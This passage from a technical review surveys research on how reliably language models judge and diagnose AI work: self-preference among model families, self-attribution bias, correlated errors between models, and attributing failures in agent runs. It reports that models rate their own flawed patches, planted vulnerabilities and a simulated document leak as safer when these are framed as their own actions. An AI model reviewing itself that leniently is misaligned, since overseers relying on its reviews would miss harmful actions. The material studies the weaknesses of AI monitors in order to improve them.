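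*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges from four families of open models favor their own family's answers. No model judged its own text. For each family, the study compared the support its answers received from its own judge with the support they received from the other three. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama. The paper also shows that the most natural measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, is misleading. That measure made Qwen look strongly biased largely because Qwen's answers were the best.

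Much of this effect may come from the familiarity that Wataoka and colleagues described. On average, judges assigned each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned to a token of an unrelated model's answer. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though the researchers caution that this doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause. The order of the answers was a more serious problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

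*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, while Llama judges had no strong preference for other Llama models. This bias was comparatively low on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

Tests of newer models have found less self-preference. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used a task closer to diagnosis, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how parts of a network work. Neither model consistently favoured its own family. The GPT judge gave explanations written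 with GPT-5.4 an average score of 0.48, and the Gemini judge gave them 0.58.

A family preference of a few points can decide a close contest, but it's unlikely to hide an obvious error.

### The same action, presented as the model's own

An agent that reviews its own work usually sees one action and has nothing to compare it with. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this situation with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared three conditions, described here for a code patch (a proposed change to a program):

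- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: the patch appears in the user's message in a new conversation.

The patch is the same each time, so its quality and style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

In one task, the models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then tested which patches worked. AUROC here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. GPT-5 therefore misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 when it rated a patch in the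 same response that contained it. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was greatest for the patches that a review is meant to catch.

These figures cover one model's patches, so the drop could differ for other models. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. The format therefore lowered AUROC mainly when the rater had actually written the patch.

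Another task concerned security. The researchers added comments to the code, supposedly from its maintainer, that induced the models to write a vulnerability. They kept only the patches that contained it. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

In a simulation where an AI system handles a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. The opposite pattern, with a high rating for its own action and a low one in a fresh context, was five to ten times less common.

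Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings, whose averages typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, named another model or didn't mention authorship. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran a similar test in which models scored an agent's transcripts after being told that either Claude or another leading model had written them. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more lenient towards the supposed Claude transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism.

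Anthropic had a weaker model write all of those transcripts so that the judges could not recognize their own work. The test also presented the transcripts as material to review. A model could therefore do well on it and still be biased when asked about its own previous turn.

Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of its own code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

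Developers may miss the problem because they often test reviewers on ready-made examples. A reviewer that does well on other models' patches can do worse on its own patches, so a developer who uses those examples to set an approval threshold may let through more bad patches than expected. Ready-made examples do sometimes reveal the problem. In scenarios involving phishing emails and other scams, ratings shifted when actions the researchers had written in advance appeared as the model's own. The experiments did not include long agent runs, where the effect could be stronger or weaker.

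Most requests for a self-diagnosis resemble the previous-turn condition, because the user asks about the failure in the conversation where it happened. OpenAI's confessions method also has the model report in the same conversation, but these experiments didn't test a model trained to confess.

### Correcting other people's errors

Khullar and colleagues asked models for a rating, whereas *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fix an error without being asked to check for one. Each test places the same error either at the start of the model's own response, which the model can continue, or in the user's message. In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the inserted text gives the answer as 3. The model ends its response without comment when the error is in its own response but corrects the sum when the error is in the user's message, so it can produce the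 right answer.

The blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when the error was in the model's own turn. This gap, called the blind spot, was 57% for Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't write long chains of thought.

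Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these models' blind spot by an average of 89.3%. The table shows how often they reached the correct answer:

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

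A single word can't supply missing knowledge, so the models must have been able to correct many of these errors but didn't. Tsui attributes this to training, where ordinary example answers are polished and rarely include a correction. In the datasets of such answers that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets of reasoning written by other models, the medians were 30 and 170.

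Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Tsui suggests that reinforcement learning helps because it rewards a correct final answer even if the model made mistakes along the way, so the model can learn to recover from them. A model can also learn to correct itself by imitation. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, without reinforcement learning, and its blind spot shrank by 76%.

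Users can turn Qwen3-14B's reasoning on or off without changing its weights, so its results show how much recovery from errors depends on the habit of writing corrections. Averaged over the three sets of questions, it recovered from errors in its own turn 11.7% of the time with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. Their activations differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the model's turn or the user's message. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own turn raised its accuracy on school maths from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. The difference therefore affects whether the model corrects itself, but it can't be the whole explanation, since "Wait" also gets the model to correct itself while barely changing the difference.

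The experiment's design partly explains the size of the blind spot. A user's false statement invites correction, but nobody asks the model to check the start of its own response. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of starting a new turn.

This may also explain why reasoning nearly removes the blind spot but not self-attribution bias. A reasoning model can catch mistakes while it works on an answer, so when it later rates the finished answer, the remaining mistakes are ones its reasoning has already missed.

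### What a fresh context removes

Tests with inserted errors show that a model can fail to use knowledge it has, but they don't measure how often this causes ordinary mistakes. Tsui therefore took errors that small models had made on their own and showed them back to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In the other cases, they may have lacked the knowledge needed to answer correctly, which moving the error into a user's message can't provide.

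*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh context helps a model review its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

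| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh context, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, finished work and original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

A fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004), though the language of the review also differed. A fresh review was not clearly better than a single review in the same conversation (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had claimed that it was, but Song withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified. The fresh review and the single review in the same conversation each missed more than 70% of the errors.

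Song's results support using a fresh context less strongly than the experiments by Khullar and colleagues do, possibly because Song planted the errors. Self-attribution bias is strongest when a model reviews text it actually wrote, so Song's design may have produced little of it.

A fresh context is still an easy precaution. It removes the bias that comes from seeing the work as the model's own turn, and GPT-5's ratings of its patches show that this can happen without changing the weights. It also keeps whatever privileged access the weights provide. But it doesn't remove the model's preference for familiar text or fill any gap in its knowledge. Gemma would probably misread `randomNum` again in a new conversation, because the names `max` and `min` would still be there.

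Those problems are a reason to use a reviewer with different weights, preferably from another model family. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) studied judges that had been misled by cues such as an appeal to authority. When a second Qwen model checked Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts, accuracy on the authority cues rose from 66.5% to 74.0%. A reviewer from a different family did better on three of the four kinds of cue, but the best reviewer depended on the cue. Even unrelated models can make the same mistake, so a reviewer with different weights isn't always independent.

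### Judging the work and explaining the failure

In the experiments on these three effects, models give a verdict, a score or a correction, but they aren't asked what caused the failure. A reviewer that rejected Gemma's range of 2 to 9 might be unable to explain why Gemma gave it. Even a reviewer with no stake in the work can be wrong about the cause, as Claude Opus 4.8 often was when it explained another model's verdicts on users' behaviour.

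Song's best reviews came from a model that saw only the finished work. That may be enough to find a mistake, but finding its cause requires the full transcript, because the cause may be anywhere in it. A model diagnosing a failure in a fresh context should therefore be given the whole transcript, presented as a record to examine.

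## How often different models make the same mistake

Asking a second model to check a diagnosis works best if the two models' mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If each of two independent checkers accepts one wrong diagnosis in ten, both will accept only one in a hundred. If they tend to accept the same wrong diagnoses, the second check adds much less, and no one can tell this from their agreement alone.

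### Programs that failed together

Engineers relied on the assumption that separately built systems fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses whichever answer most of the programs give. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

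Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. Every input that made the second program fail in this way also made the first one fail. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. They suggest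 that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in place of the students. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was to use the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of faulty programs, 87 of 158 from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of 52 from the same system.

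Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting therefore removed the faults that only one program in a group had, but not the circle fault when two of the three shared it, because the wrong answer then won the vote.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured the benefit of voting among programs written by twelve models for 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to which tests their programs failed.

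### The false-agreement formula

False agreement occurs when two models both judge a false claim to be true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that its rate depends only on the models' error rates, p1 and p2, and the correlation between their errors, ρ. Each error rate is the fraction of false claims that the model accepts.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each false claim, let E1 be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define E2 in the same way for the second model. E1 has an average of p1 and a standard deviation of √(p1(1−p1)). The product E1·E2 is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. By definition, the correlation is:

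ρ = (FA − p1·p2) / (√(p1(1−p1)) · √(p2(1−p2)))

Solving for FA gives:

FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that occurs because the models tend to be wrong about the same claims.

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises by 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, to about 2.5%, where 0.300 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two models' errors. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the more accurate model rejects the other 95% of false claims.

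| Error correlation | False claims that both models accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

The last column equals 1 − FA/p2, where p2 is the better model's error rate. At a correlation of 0.3, the better model accepts 50 of every 1,000 false claims, and the other model rejects only about half of those 50.

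A checker with less correlated errors isn't necessarily better. Suppose a developer replaces the model that accepts 10% of false claims with one that accepts 20%, but whose errors are half as correlated with the other model's (0.15). The false-agreement rate falls only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

### Shared errors on questions with known answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the choices matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared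 with 13% for random choices.

Some of the excess is expected because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. These rates also measure something different from ρ, which reflects whether two models fail on the same questions. Two models can fail on the same multiple-choice question and still disagree, which would alert an investigator. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so models that fail on the same claim always agree.

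On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised the matching rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also chose the same wrong options more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some pairs were alike for no known reason. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

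Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models that were less accurate than the grading model, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. They measured similarity with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which takes account of how much probability a model gives each option:

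CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models, as accurate as these two, would do so. Suppose two models each give the right option a 70% probability, on average, on questions with four options. Unrelated models would both choose the right option 49% of the time and the same wrong option 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If the two models actually agree 64% of the time, their CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

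Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA, which measures how similar models' mistakes are, was higher in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. They also found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy, so the preference for related models may be part of this broader preference.

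The trend seems to reverse in code, where Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The difference may come from the tasks. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and strong models may tend to pick the same one, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. Neither study tested this explanation.

Forecasting gives the highest correlations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models might have learned in training left the average correlation almost unchanged. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to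 0.3 for human forecasters.

Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), which inflates these figures. The outcome is the same for every model, so it pushes all their errors in the same direction. Even two forecasters whose answers varied at random around 50% would have strongly correlated errors. The correlations therefore can't be used as ρ in the false-agreement formula, and they are weak evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs.

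### What more judges add

Because a second model may share the first one's errors, a developer might ask several. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

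Kohli estimated how many independent judges would be worth as much as these nine, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation between pairs of judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. If their errors were independent, φ would be 0 and there would be nine effective votes. As k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding judges with the same average correlation would never provide as many effective votes as three independent judges.

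The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On the two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying that judge required knowing the right answers. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

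All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them slightly less independent, raising the average correlation to 0.456 and lowering the effective votes to 1.94.

People also disagree on many of these items, so a judge's "error" may be a defensible minority view. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is better but still far from nine. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, where the right choice is less open to dispute, it had 1.99. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on that test, so judges with highly correlated errors can still be accurate, but their agreement gives an investigator little more evidence than one judge's verdict would.

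### Whether another family is a safer choice

Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, with averages of about 0.44 and 0.39. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues examined the effect of model family in more detail, using 15 open models from five families, with sizes from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They recorded each model's yes-or-no verdicts on claims from five datasets, which included simple statements of fact, reading-comprehension questions and film reviews. They also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. One kind of probe compares the average activations for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

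| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from another family lowered the error correlation with both kinds of probe, but false agreement rose slightly with the logistic probes and fell by less than a percentage point with the others. This can happen because about half of the false agreement came from the first term of the formula, p1·p2, which family doesn't directly affect. Two of the families also had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, so they raised the error rates there. Without them, the false-agreement rate was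 8.4% both within and across families with the logistic probes, and still 9.8% within and 8.9% across with the others.

Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer therefore can't infer much about how often two models will accept the same false claim just from knowing that they belong to different families.

The researchers also tested whether a second check is more independent when it uses a probe on a model's activations instead of the model's own verdict. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the threshold for the verdicts so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

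| Source of the verdict | Overlap expected by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probe (difference of averages) | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' own answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples of true and false claims, while the models answered without any. On average, a second probe exposed only 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors, depending on the kind of probe.

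### Finding shared errors without an answer key

The formula requires knowing which claims are false, but in practice an investigator asks the models because nobody knows. Gorbett and colleagues propose a consistency check that doesn't require this knowledge. The investigator pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both models about each claim separately.

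One such pair consists of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which we can tell without comparing the numbers. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. The false-agreement rate is therefore at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

The check misses what the researchers call shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so the check establishes a false-agreement rate of at least 6%. The other four are shared flips. No method can detect them from the verdicts alone, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would turn a shared flip into a correct agreement without changing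 either model's answers.

When the researchers used the models' answers without correction, the check found 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. These rates were high largely because the models tended to say yes to almost anything and so often contradicted themselves. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the check found 30% to 78%. For probes, it found 5% to 77%. The check is therefore least useful for the models a developer would most want to use, because a model that rarely contradicts itself makes mostly consistent errors.

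After the same correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false on three of the datasets. The check could establish a minimum of only 2% to 11%.

The check measures how common shared errors are but can't identify individual ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to find shared errors among the claims that both probes had accepted. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on datasets it had trained on and 0.64 on new ones. The classifier did no better with both models' activations than with those of the more informative model alone.

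An investigator could apply the consistency check to diagnoses. For Gemma's error with `randomNum`, the two claims might be "Renaming the parameters would remove the error" and "Renaming the parameters would not remove the error". It's better to test that directly by renaming the parameters, so the check is more useful for claims that no edit can settle. The two claims must also be exact opposites, because if both could be true or both false, a contradiction wouldn't prove that the models share an error.

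### Errors that another model catches

Some evidence is more encouraging about second opinions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question once in the usual way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. As models got larger, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but self-consistent errors did not.

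Self-consistent errors get past a common check, which is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and trust the answers that don't change. One method of this kind had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, so it was often worse than guessing. A model diagnosing a failure could likewise blame the same wrong cause in every fresh context, and an investigator who relied on repetition would become more confident in it.

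Other models often didn't make the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference to detect such errors. They gave a model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. The table shows how well this detected self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, where a probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

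| Second model | Family | AUROC of the combined probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

All of the second models helped, including two that were smaller than the model they were checking. Changing the model family added about 0.01, while using a much larger model added more than 0.03. This agrees with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that a checker's accuracy tends to matter more than its family.

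The 9.6% is consistent with the correlations in the other studies. It describes one pair of models, and the second model is much larger, so that model probably makes fewer errors of any kind. The figure also counts only cases where the second model repeats the same error every time. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.3, the better model accepts about 25% of the false claims that the other accepts, but only 5% of false claims overall, so a small overlap can still be several times what chance would produce. An outside model can therefore catch most of a model's persistent errors even though the two models' mistakes are correlated.

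### From true-or-false claims to diagnoses

Most of these measurements come from questions with a few fixed answers. When an investigator asks two models why an agent deleted a file, many wrong explanations are possible, so the models should make the same mistake less often.

Two studies of open-ended tasks fit this expectation. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations by four models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. At least one model made a major error in 150 passages, and in 132 of these only one model did. The study checked only translations that an earlier step had flagged as unusual, so it may have missed errors in the others. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong,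 they were wrong in the same way about 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Using two different languages lowered these rates to 22% and 6%.

Diagnoses that look different can still share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand and found that ones failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault, as the two programs that mishandled straight lines did in 1986. In the `randomNum` case, one model might attribute the error to the length of the script and another to the number of other functions in it. Both explanations would assume that the surrounding code causes the error, but Gemma made it just as often without that code. An investigator who counted these as two separate diagnoses would overestimate how many possible causes they covered.

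When two models propose different causes, an investigator knows the cause is unsettled and has more candidates to test. But often the second model only accepts or rejects the first model's diagnosis. The diagnosis is then a true-or-false claim, so the false-agreement formula applies directly. Gorbett and colleagues used claims from fixed datasets, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

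Diagnoses are also likely to have much higher error rates than the 5% and 10% in the example. When Claude Opus 4.8 explained another model's exam answers, it blamed the planted cue in 36% of the cases where the cue had made no difference. Suppose one reviewer accepts 36% of false diagnoses and another accepts 30%. If their errors were independent, about 11% of false diagnoses would get past both reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, about 17% would. Most of that 17% comes from the reviewers' individual error rates, so a developer could gain more by choosing a more accurate second reviewer than by choosing one that differs more from the first.

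Agreement between two models can be worthless as evidence if they share a habit. In the test with verdicts on users' behaviour, Opus blamed the user's opinion in every case, even when the opinion hadn't mattered. A second model that also favoured the most conspicuous cause would agree with Opus every time, whether or not the opinion was the actual cause.

Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing models by measuring their accuracy and shared errors on material similar to what they will check. For diagnoses, a developer could collect past failures, rerun them with counterfactual edits to establish which proposed causes were real, and have several models judge the same causes. The results would give each model's error rate and the correlation between the errors of every pair. This isn't possible for causes that no edit can isolate, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested,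 and investigators depend most on the models' judgment in those cases.

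## Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

When an agent fails at a long task, an investigator has to find where the run went wrong before looking for the cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the lists but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. The answer given at step 19 was five films, but the correct answer was six.

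Step 19 only repeats the result of step 16, so it doesn't look wrong by itself. Step 16 looks wrong only when compared with the table from step 12. In a longer run, other mistakes that didn't affect the outcome may also fall between the decisive one and its symptom.

Failure attribution is the task of reading the transcript of a failed run and naming the decisive step and the agent that took it. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. In simplified form, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define it as:

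k = min { j : some replacement for step j makes the rerun succeed }

The rerun keeps everything before step j, inserts the replacement and regenerates everything after it, so it is a counterfactual edit partway through a run. The definition takes the earliest repairable step because there may be several. Writing "six" at step 19 would also have fixed the film run, but step 16 comes first.

### Three ways to read a transcript

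*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used benchmark of 184 failed runs. An algorithm assembled the groups of agents behind 126 of the runs, and people designed the system behind the other 58. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), all the agents ran on GPT-4o. Human annotators read the transcripts and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, without rerunning the agents.

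The benchmark came with three strategies for an AI judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole transcript and names the step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the transcript in order and stops at the first step that it considers the decisive mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then divides that half, and so on.

Models were better at naming the agent at fault when they read the whole transcript, but better at naming the step when they read it in increments. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the leading models' original accuracy on the step at below 10%. Part of the problem was how the task was presented. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the transcript and added a reminder of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-designed system's runs rose from 6% to 24%.

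Another 2025 project, MAST, sorted failures in more than 1,600 transcripts into 14 types. According to Huo and colleagues, it concluded that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors.

### Whether the method matters more than the model

Deng and colleagues compared eight methods on all 184 Who&When runs, using the same three models for each. Their own method, DeFA, works in stages. A model first maps which steps used information or instructions from earlier ones. It then flags suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, it compares the candidate steps and judges which correction would have saved the run. For five of the eight methods, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the method named the exact step.

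| Method | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| ErrorProbe, which traces back from symptoms | 43.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 48.9% | 50.0% |

Accuracy varied by about 35 percentage points between methods and by at most 7 between models. However, much of the gap between methods comes from near misses. If an answer one step away also counts as correct, the all-at-once judge scores 46% to 47% and DeFA 55% to 57%. If answers up to three steps away count, the all-at-once judge using DeepSeek does better than DeFA. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from DeFA, the more elaborate method.

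The three models may also be too similar to show how much the model matters. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used simple prompts with seven small open models and five leading ones. On the algorithm-generated runs, the small models named the right step in 8% to 22% of cases and the leading ones in 43% to 52%. On the others, which are longer, the ranges were 0% to 11% and 25% to 39%. Weighted by the number of runs of each kind, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy comes to about 47%, close to what DeFA achieved with other models. (Zheng and colleagues ran the leading models through the programming tool Cursor, which may have helped them.)

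A better method may therefore add less when the model is strong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its tool, AgentScope, annotates each step with its purpose, its action and any missing information. It then checks separately for each of ten types of failure, such as an action that doesn't match its stated purpose or a loop of repeated steps. Finally, a model chooses the detected failure that best explains the outcome.

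Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on Who&When and on their own dataset, AgentErrata, which contains 303 runs that had succeeded until the researchers inserted a failure. These are the percentages of exact steps found when the judge didn't have the correct answer to the task:

| Runs | Model | All at once | Step by step | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | GPT-4o | 2% | 9% | 30% |
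| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | 3% | 1% | 31% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | GPT-4o | 17% | 15% | 29% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | GPT-5.1 | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Who&When, hand-designed | GPT-4o | 5% | 17% | 22% |
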